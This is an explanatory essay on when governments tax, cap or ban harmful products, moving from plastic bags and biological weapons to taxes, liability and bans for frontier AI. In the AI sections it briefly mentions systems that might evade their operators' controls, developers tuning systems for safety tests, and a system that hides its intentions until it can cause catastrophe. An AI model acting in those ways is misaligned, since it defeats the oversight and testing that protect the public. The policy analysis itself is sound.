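Many local rules in California banned thin plastic bags and required shops to charge for paper ones. Taylor and Villas-Boas (2015), in *Bans versus Fees*, found that these rules eliminated thin plastic bags at the checkout and increased the use of reusable bags, but also of paper ones. Taylor (2017), in *Bag "Leakage"*, compared places that adopted the rules at different times and showed that shoppers also bought more bin bags. In the published version, the bans eliminated 40 million lb of carryout bags, but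 people bought 12 million lb more bin bags. Sales of small bin bags rose by 120 per cent, and sales of tall ones by only 6 per cent. Before the bans, people had reused 12 to 22 per cent of their carryout bags as bin liners.

A later study, described in the University of Georgia's *Plastic bag bans may drive other bag sales*, found a similar pattern. In Californian communities with bag rules, sales of 4-gallon bin bags rose by 55 to 75 per cent, while sales of 13-gallon bags hardly changed.

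The extra bin bags cancel 30 per cent of the saving in plastic use. They matter much less if the law is meant to reduce litter in the sea, because a bag full of rubbish usually goes to a landfill instead of blowing away.

### Biological weapons

Nobody seems to have considered taxing governments for making biological weapons. These weapons are valuable to their owners because they can kill or disable people, so there was no beneficial use for a tax to preserve. There was also no world government to collect it. Even a small stock is dangerous if the disease spreads.

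The United States and Britain, which led the move to ban biological weapons, had little to lose because they had nuclear weapons. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had already given up its programme and proposed a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer such weapons. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban also covers all toxins, whether they come from organisms or a laboratory.

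The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention provided for inspections and banned research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections on its territory, and Cross (2021) reports that the American negotiator regarded the treaty as a "gentleman's agreement".

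At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership decided to greatly expand its secret biological weapons programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them part of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Its reserve factories could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme any country has had.

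Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons program in October 1989, when the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government up to fifteen times to close the program, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories, but talks on how to conduct the inspections collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

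CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists on another continent can detect a secret factory. A biological weapons laboratory releases nothing that distant instruments can measure, and much of its equipment can also make vaccines. Negotiators met 24 times over seven years without agreeing on how to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty has a complaints procedure, but the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* says that only Russia has used it, in 2022, to pursue a debunked story about laboratories in Ukraine.

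The Soviet violations of the Biological Weapons Convention don't show that a tax would have worked better, because a government that hides its laboratories from inspectors would also hide them from a tax collector. They also don't show that the treaty was useless, because nobody knows how many other countries would have built biological weapons without it.

### Steps towards a ban

| | Does the harm rise with quantity? | Substitutes | How breaches came to light | Order of policies |
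|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, and it builds up over decades | Cheap in new equipment, dear in old | Import records, later air measurements | Tradable cap, tax, ban |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, and small amounts also harm | Cheap, except for some old engines | Refiners' reports, later audits | Falling limits with trading, ban |
| Plastic bags | Only with the bags that become litter | Cheap, but some do harm too | Anyone at the till can see | Varies; in Chicago a ban, then a tax |
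| Biological weapons | Yes, but a small stock can be catastrophic | Other weapons | A defector | Ban |

In theory, a ban sacrifices little when the harm exceeds the benefit at every quantity, as it will if the harm is large and substitutes are cheap. CFCs and leaded petrol fit this description only by the time the bans took effect. Both were dangerous long before 1996, but by then fewer people depended on old cars and equipment. Governments banned new supplies only after most new machines no longer needed them.

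Governments didn't simply wait for substitutes to become cheap. Newell and Rogers cite evidence that stricter limits on lead prompted refineries to install the equipment that replaced it, and chemical companies developed new refrigerants while governments were restricting the old ones. If regulators had refused to act until good substitutes existed, those substitutes might have taken much longer to arrive.

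The American limits on both products helped prepare for a ban. They gave people time to use their old machines until they wore out, and the price of lead rights showed how much it cost refiners to give up a gram of lead. The limits also meant that some companies, such as refiners that had already paid for new equipment, would lose money if the government relaxed them.

But a tax or cap can be recognised as a step towards a ban only in hindsight. Governments have taxed alcohol and petrol for generations without moving towards a ban, and Chicago replaced a ban with a tax. A government that starts with a tax or cap also accepts the harm done before a ban. That was tolerable for lead because each year's delay added a limited amount of damage. If a technology's first use might cause most of the harm, a tax or cap that still allows some use may not prevent it.

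Plastic bags fit the theory worst. One bag does little harm on average, many people put their bags to good use, and the closest substitutes are also bags. These facts favour a small charge on all bags, yet Homonoff and colleagues describe bans on plastic bags as the most common policy in the United States. Such bans are easy to enforce, which may explain part of their appeal, but it is hard to argue that plastic bags do so much harm that no price could be right. Biological weapons fit the economic case for a ban very well, but the ban did not stop the country with the largest programme because nobody could check whether it was complying.

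Four selected cases can't prove a general rule. No comparable country taxed CFCs heavily and left production otherwise unlimited, so nobody knows whether a tax alone would have worked as well. Researchers also write more about policies that dealt with a proven danger than about those that didn't. If a government bans a technology that would have proved harmless, there is no decline in harm to measure, and the people who would have benefited from the technology may never learn what they lost.

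## Taxes and liability for dangerous AI

Governments have not yet settled how to treat artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible harms range from higher electricity bills near data centres to the death of everyone alive. The gravest fears concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Such a system might help somebody design a biological weapon, or it might pursue goals that its makers never intended. Even the field's pioneers disagree about the danger, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about threats to humanity, while Yann LeCun has dismissed such worries as overblown. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Jones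 (2025) cites the survey in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

### What the AI taxes of 2026 are for

Most of the AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 were not meant to prevent a catastrophe. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on the stock of large AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Some economists also want a corrective tax on automation, because a firm that replaces its workers ignores the sales that other firms lose when those workers stop spending.

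These taxes might reduce the danger a little by making the whole industry smaller, but none of them would be lower for a developer that made its system less likely to cause a disaster.

The revenue could still pay for safety. Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, redistribute the gains, and fund the officials who oversee the industry. Jones estimates how much is worth spending to reduce existential risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and nobody knows how much. Even so, in most of the cases Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of national output every year, or about $850 per American. The exceptions were cases where the risk was low and spending did little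 to reduce it.

Raising money and preventing disasters can conflict. A corrective tax on a very dangerous system should stop the system and collect nothing, but a government that relies on AI revenue to support displaced workers will want the industry to keep growing.

### What a government could tax

A tax meant to prevent catastrophes has to rise with the danger. Nobody can measure danger directly, so a government would have to tax something correlated with it.

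Governments could tax the computation that developers use to train a system. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable systems, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But the tax would also reward developers for finding methods that need less computation. Suppose a developer would owe $100 million for a training run, then finds a way to reach the same abilities with half the computation. The tax falls to $50 million while the danger stays the same. The tax would also be the same for a system that predicts the weather and an equally large one that writes computer viruses.

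A tax on training data would track the danger less closely. Faivre and Cen report that GPT-3, an early language model, was trained on about 240 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the later Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Under a tax per token, Llama 3's developer would have owed about sixty times as much as GPT-3's, but a few thousand pages of virology may add more danger than a trillion tokens of novels and recipes. The revenue could compensate the writers whose work the companies used.

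Governments could instead tax the tokens that a system produces for its users. This would work for harms that grow with use, such as demand for electricity, but poorly for catastrophes. One conversation about a weapon may do more harm than a billion about homework, and anyone running a stolen copy of the system would avoid the tax.

The remaining option is to tax measured risk. Testers could check whether a system will help someone plan an attack or will evade its operators' controls, and officials could set the tax according to the results. This tax would track the danger most closely, but it would be only as accurate as the tests. Lower taxes for good results would also give developers a reason to prepare their systems for the tests instead of making them safer.

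Even the simplest measures raise problems of definition. Utilities already meter a data centre's electricity, but Faivre and Cen point out that it is hard to say how much serves AI, since a search engine, for example, produces results that later become training data. In America, though, taxes have a practical advantage over most other rules, because Congress can pass them with a simple majority, whereas a minority of senators can block ordinary legislation.

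### The first system with a new ability

Commenters on online forums have objected to these taxes because the first developer to reach a new and dangerous ability, they argue, causes most of the added risk. Suppose the first system that can design a pandemic virus adds a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, and each later system like it adds a one in 100,000 chance. A tax per unit of computation applies the same rate to all of them. The first developer would pay far too little and, if the rate reflects the average risk, the others would pay too much.

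The first AI system with a new ability poses the same problem as a chemical that causes a fixed harm however little of it is used. An entry charge on that system could in principle solve the problem, but officials would have to predict which training run would produce the ability.

A government setting a charge for dangerous AI would also have to decide how much risk the first developer adds. If a rival would reach the same ability three months later anyway, the first developer has only brought the danger forward by three months. If the charge would stop the rival too, the first developer is responsible for all of the danger. A government should therefore base the charge on all the added risk if it can charge every developer, but the case for doing so is weaker if it can charge only some of them.

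Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that taxes act too late. This is true of taxes on profits or tokens, which companies owe only once a system is in use. A charge due before training starts would avoid the delay, but assessors would have to judge a system that doesn't exist yet. They could charge again before release, when they had a system to test, but that would be too late if the system did its damage during training.

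### Learning from quiet years

A regulator may become better informed just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case every sector using it does harm and some can't switch back. They suggest, for example, that secondary schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

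Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. In one example, the technology starts with a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. So adoption should begin in the sectors where misuse would do the least damage and spread to the others as confidence grows.

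Adoption should be slow, and even slower when the new technology is better. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, adoption takes almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and waiting a few years loses relatively little when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time.

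Firms left to themselves adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. A tax on use in each sector can correct this. The right tax is

*τ* = *μλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q*/(*ρ* − *g*).

Here *μ* is the current chance that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster arrives, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. *Q* is the technology's quality, which in the example equals the sector's yearly output. The harm is *δQ* a year, of which the firm bears *γQ*. *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g* is the technology's growth rate.

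With the example's starting figures, the chance that a disaster strikes in a given year and traps the sector is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. The harm then lasts for ever, growing at 2.6 per cent a year and discounted at 4 per cent, so its present value is about 71 times its yearly amount. If the yearly harm to others equals the sector's output, the tax is about 36 per cent of output. If the harm is three times output, the tax is 107 per cent, and no firm would use the technology. After 20 years without a disaster, these taxes fall to about 15 and 45 per cent, so in the more harmful sectors the right tax is effectively a ban at first and gradually becomes an ordinary tax.

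A government may not know enough to set a different tax rate for each sector. Under a single rate, the firms that would themselves lose least in a disaster adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax delays that company along with everyone else but doesn't change the order in which firms adopt. A moratorium on use in the most harmful sectors can make those sectors adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some moratorium of this kind improves on leaving firms alone, and find that combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone.

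Acemoglu and Lensman's model treats the technology as a single thing that is either disastrous or not. Frontier AI keeps changing, so ten years without a disaster from weak systems provide little evidence about whether a much stronger one is safe. They also assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, they learn less by waiting.

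### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues consider a developer that can either release a system to everyone or first test it on a limited group. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and that the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

Making a developer pay for any harm afterwards can fail to deter it if it underestimates the risk, even if it can afford to pay. Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and might do $10 billion of harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent, so it expects $2 billion of harm. The developer puts the chance at 5 per cent, so it expects to pay $500 million and releases the system. An insurer might correct the developer's estimate, but a developer this optimistic won't see the point of buying insurance unless it has to.

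A tax charged in advance can use the regulator's estimate instead. In the model, this works for the final release decision, because the regulator can take all the revenue from any system it considers too harmful. It fails for testing before release, because optimistic developers test on too many people and a single tax rate can't correct each of them by the right amount.

Suppose finding out whether a system is safe is worth $10 million, and a test on *n* people reveals the answer with probability √(*n*/100,000). The regulator expects each tester to cause $100 of harm, after subtracting what the tester gains. One developer agrees, while another expects only $50. Both developers are liable for any harm they cause.

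| Developer's estimate of harm per tester | Liability alone | Liability and a tax of $50 a tester | Liability and a limit of 25,000 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25,000 testers, worth $2.5 million | 11,111 testers, worth $2.2 million | 25,000 testers, worth $2.5 million |
| $50 | 100,000 testers, worth nothing | 25,000 testers, worth $2.5 million | 25,000 testers, worth $2.5 million |

The tax corrects the optimist but makes the other developer test too little. The regulator could ask each developer what it believes and adjust the tax to match, but optimists would pretend to be worried to pay less. The limit works for both developers because it doesn't depend on their beliefs.

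Guerreiro and colleagues derive a two-stage rule from this. If a system's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows a limited test, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. They compare this approach to Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The project restricted the release of the Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about its risks before wider use.

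The result does not rule out every tax. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax would work as well as the limit if it jumped at the limit and confiscated the revenue of anyone who exceeded it. Kaplow and Shavell similarly described a cap as a peculiar kind of tax. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimists are right, the limit needlessly delays a useful product.

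The rule depends on being able to withdraw a system that turns out badly. If release can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to copy, there can be no test stage. The regulator should then allow the systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. A small test also doesn't protect against a disaster that a single tester could start.

### Liability for the untested alternative

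*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful. Researchers can improve either one, and people learn about the harm mainly by using them. In this model, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

This ranking holds only when the harm is moderate. Suppose a technology is worth 100 in its first version and 200 after researchers improve it, and either version causes harm of 150. Only the improved version is worth using. A ban on use would discourage the research needed to improve the technology, while a tax of 150 would leave researchers a reason to continue. If the harm were 250, it would exceed the value of even the improved version, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for prohibition. If the harm were 50,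 there would be no reason to ban even the first version.

Liability does better than a tax in this model because Gans assumes that governments tax only harms already shown to exist. Suppose users can choose between the improved technology, with its known harm of 150, and a new alternative worth 100 that has a 40 per cent chance of doing the same harm. Society gains 50 on average from the first and 40 from the second. If the government taxes only the first, users keep 50 from it and 100 from the alternative, so they choose the alternative. If users are instead liable for any harm that follows, they expect to pay 60 for the alternative and keep only 40, so they choose the improved technology.

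Liability works only if users can pay the damages. If damages can't exceed the 100 that the alternative is worth, users expect to pay only 40 and again prefer the alternative. Gans also finds that taxes alone could produce the best outcome if the government were willing to tax the alternative on its expected harm. Liability therefore has an advantage partly because governments are politically cautious about taxing unproven harms. Human extinction would be much worse than a middling harm, and nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

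### Weil's punitive damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to make liability effective for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Developers of the most advanced systems would be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause, as people who use explosives are for the harm they cause. If a system caused a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

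Suppose a system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no developer could pay $100 trillion after the disaster. Suppose the system will also probably cause five smaller accidents of the same general kind, each doing $2 million of damage. If courts add $200 million to the damages for each accident, the developer expects to pay the $1 billion in amounts it can afford, which gives it a reason to make the system safer before any disaster.

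Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available for compensation. It also helps with the disagreement that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, since the premium depends on the insurer's view of the risk instead of the developer's. But compulsory insurance becomes a ban if nobody will sell the cover, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

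American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards would be constitutional if they were much more than nine times the victim's compensation. The $200 million award would be a hundred times the compensation. Legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't repeal the constitutional limit. They might do better to have the government collect the payment as a tax on accidents.

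Critics also doubt that the smaller accidents will happen. A system able to hide its intentions might behave perfectly until it could do enormous damage, and its developer would owe nothing before then. A developer could also prevent or conceal the small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that give warnings, such as a system that helps with several small cyberattacks before it helps with a large one. Even then, a court would have to guess the very small probability of a disaster that didn't occur, though it would know more than a regulator who judged the system before release, because it could examine what went wrong.

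### How much risk is worth taking

Taxing dangerous AI in advance avoids waiting for an accident, but the tax for risking extinction would be enormous. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, losing them all would cost $80,000 trillion. In September 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. For a developer worth that much, a tax equal to the expected harm would exceed the company's entire value if the risk of extinction were above about 1 in 57,000 ($1.4 trillion divided by $80,000 trillion).

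This calculation leaves out the benefits to everyone else. A company's value reflects the profits its owners expect, but much of the gain from a new medicine or a cheaper service goes to patients and customers. A tax that ignored those benefits would stop some projects worth their risk, so the regulator should subtract the benefits from the tax. The $10 million figure is also American, and people in poorer countries usually accept less money for a given risk.

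| Total gain from the project | Break-even risk at $10 million a life | Break-even risk at $1 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion (the company's value) | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| $14 trillion | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 570 |
| $140 trillion | 1 in 570 | 1 in 57 |

The median researcher's estimate of 5 per cent, or 1 in 20, is higher than every figure in the table, but it covers AI as a whole. The risk from any one system could be much smaller. Someone who estimated that risk at 1 in 10,000 would accept the project in every case except the one where only the company's value counts and a life is valued at $10 million.

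In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) counts the gains to everybody in a model where each year of using advanced AI makes people 10 per cent richer but carries a fixed chance of extinction. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 per cent gain, so AI is worth using. At 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent, and people should stop at once. The gain and loss are equal when the chance is about 1.7 per cent.

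As people grow richer, they have more to lose, so they should eventually stop even at the lower risk. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them.

| How extra consumption loses value, with a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same satisfaction (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33 per cent |
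| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27 per cent | 2 per cent |

In the lower two rows, satisfaction has an upper limit, however rich people become. With a risk aversion of 2, life today scores 6 on Jones's scale and unlimited wealth would score 7, so unlimited wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Even the cautious answer of 4 per cent is more than 2,000 times the break-even risk of 1 in 57,000. Most of the difference comes from assuming that AI makes everybody 10 per cent richer every year, about five times the growth Americans are used to. Jones chose that rate to be generous to AI, and he calls the 1 and 2 per cent risks "completely made up".

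He found one important exception to the caution in the lower rows. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people are weighing the risk of death against extra years of life, and the value of those years doesn't shrink as people get richer. Someone who cared only about living longer might accept any risk of death below one half to extend their remaining 40 years to 80. This calculation leaves out people who aren't born yet, whom extinction would prevent from ever living.

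A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, summarises Jones's paper and considers some extensions. The post originally reported results on when to pause AI, but a correction in August 2025 explained that the program had found an answer that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The corrected program found that a pause was worthwhile in some of those cases.

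## Bans on dangerous AI

When the people in Jones's model decide to stop using AI, they all stop at once. A real ban has to define what it forbids and carry a penalty that developers fear. The European Union already bans some uses of AI. Campaigners and some American legislators want to ban the most powerful systems altogether.

### What Europe already forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans eight practices. It bans using AI to manipulate people into decisions that seriously harm them, or to exploit their age, disability or poverty to the same end. It also bans scoring people on their general conduct and then penalising them in unrelated matters, predicting crimes from personality alone, and building face-recognition databases from pictures collected indiscriminately online. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for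 medical or safety reasons. AI may not be used to infer someone's race, religion or politics from biometric data, and police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. From 2 December 2026 the list also covers AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

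The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €200 billion, that is €14 billion. If a forbidden practice does €5 billion of harm and regulators catch one offender in ten, Posner's formula, which divides the harm by the chance of catching the offender, gives a fine of €50 billion. The Act allows only €14 billion, so the company's expected fine is €1.4 billion, far less than the harm it causes. If the practice earns more than that, the company can expect to profit from breaking the law.

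The limit on fines hardly matters for most of the practices on the list. No company is likely to earn €1.4 billion from reading pupils' emotions, and the authorities can also end the gain by ordering it to withdraw the system. The limit matters more when the possible harm is out of proportion to a company's sales. A developer valued at $1.4 trillion with annual sales of $50 billion would risk a fine of at most $3.5 billion, or 0.25 per cent of its value, however much harm it did.

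Article 5 also sets no limit on how capable a system may be. A company could train a system far more intelligent than any person without breaching the article, as long as nobody used the system for a forbidden purpose.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at most mental tasks. They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's own polling, in which 64 per cent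 of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

The two conditions make this a moratorium. A government that adopted them would have to decide whose agreement counts. Hinton and LeCun have disagreed for years about whether AI threatens humanity. If a handful of dissenters can block a consensus, the moratorium may never end.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law banning artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early that month, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. By 23 September, when Sanders introduced the bill, the first part of the definition covered only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil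 Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The earlier wording could have covered many existing chatbots, which already match an ordinary person at a broad range of tasks.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on less powerful systems if the computation used to train them exceeded a legal limit, called a compute threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train or modify a system above the threshold, or deploy one that hadn't already been released.

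People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which means being dissolved and losing their charters, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Neither penalty depends on a company's sales, so the bill avoids the weakness of the European fines.

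In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (common AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them at a monitored site. People could still use existing AI systems.

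| Proposal | What it forbids | When the ban ends | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Left to governments |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence, and systems with traits that could lead to it | Never | Prison, dissolution of companies |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training or modifying systems above 10²⁵ operations | When the new department is staffed and has set safety rules | As above |
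| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | When developers can build it safely, possibly after decades | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions |

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, called for a pause and a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

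The election improves the bill's chances, but obstacles remain. The bill was still in committee in November, and if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump can veto any version that passes, and he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might vote for that.

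### Defining something nobody has built

A court can identify a nuclear weapon by what it contains, but nobody can tell whether an AI system is superintelligent by inspecting it, because its abilities develop during training and testers discover them afterwards. A ban on superintelligence could therefore fail because a developer might build a superintelligent system before knowing that it was one.

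Sanders and Casar try to avoid this problem by also forbidding "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research. An opinion article, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objects that this covers systems already in use. It points out that the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The full press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, confirms this.

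Some supporters would reply that the most capable systems are already too dangerous and the bill ought to cover them. In that case, the bill would ban much of the present industry, and its sponsors should defend it on those terms. The bill is also vague about what counts as "greatly" accelerating, even though an engineer could face 20 years in prison. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is unclear whether that doubling would qualify. A narrower bill would drop the other traits but would still have to define this one.

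A compute threshold is much clearer, since a developer can calculate before training starts whether a run will exceed it. But compute is a poor measure of danger. A threshold could ban a very large but harmless weather model and allow a small, deadly model trained on virology papers. Scher and colleagues admit that some systems already in use exceed the limit in their proposed treaty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times that limit.

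They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in about four years at the slowest rate and in just over a year at the fastest.

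Lowering the limit every year would keep pace, but each reduction would forbid more harmless systems. The alternative is to restrict the research itself. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably require some such restriction. One way to enforce it would be to track researchers and regularly interview them about their work, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

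A size threshold works better for deciding which AI systems to inspect than for deciding which to ban. Officials would test every system above the threshold and ban only those found to be dangerous, so a large but harmless weather model would remain legal. A dangerous virology model could still be small enough to escape inspection, so that risk needs a separate rule.

### Finding hidden training runs

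Bans are easiest to enforce when there are few producers and outsiders can see their equipment, and AI training currently fits that description well. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips.

The 16-chip limit in the MIRI treaty is based on how long large runs would take on so few chips. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They would pass 10²², above which the treaty requires approval, in about two weeks, so only small runs would be easy to hide.

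Barnett, who also works at MIRI and helped write the treaty, argues that governments may lose this advantage. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips to more places, and engineers are learning to split one training run between distant sites, so that each site looks too small to matter. Training a given system also takes less computation over time, which helps owners of 16 chips too. At the rates he cites, after 1.5 to 5.5 years of progress, 16 chips could train within a year a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

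A ban is far harder to enforce once somebody has trained a dangerous system, because running a model takes only a few chips. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. A government could order a company to delete a model, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy survives. Barnett concludes that a ban has to stop the training. Guerreiro and colleagues' rule of testing a system on a few people and withdrawing it if the results are bad would come too late for such a system.

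Barnett also argues that governments won't see the point of no return coming, since nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many. Taken alone, this argument is too broad, because someone could make it in any year about almost any technology. But Barnett's recommendations are fairly modest. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip-making concentrated and make developers report what their systems can do. These measures would preserve the option of a ban in case later evidence justifies one, without stopping anyone from training AI systems. A government that wanted to tax training would need most of the same information.

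Rival states can agree to intrusive inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons under the START treaties. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, which is partly why it failed to stop the Soviet programme. AI falls between these cases because a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily, but a secret research group needs only offices and some chips.

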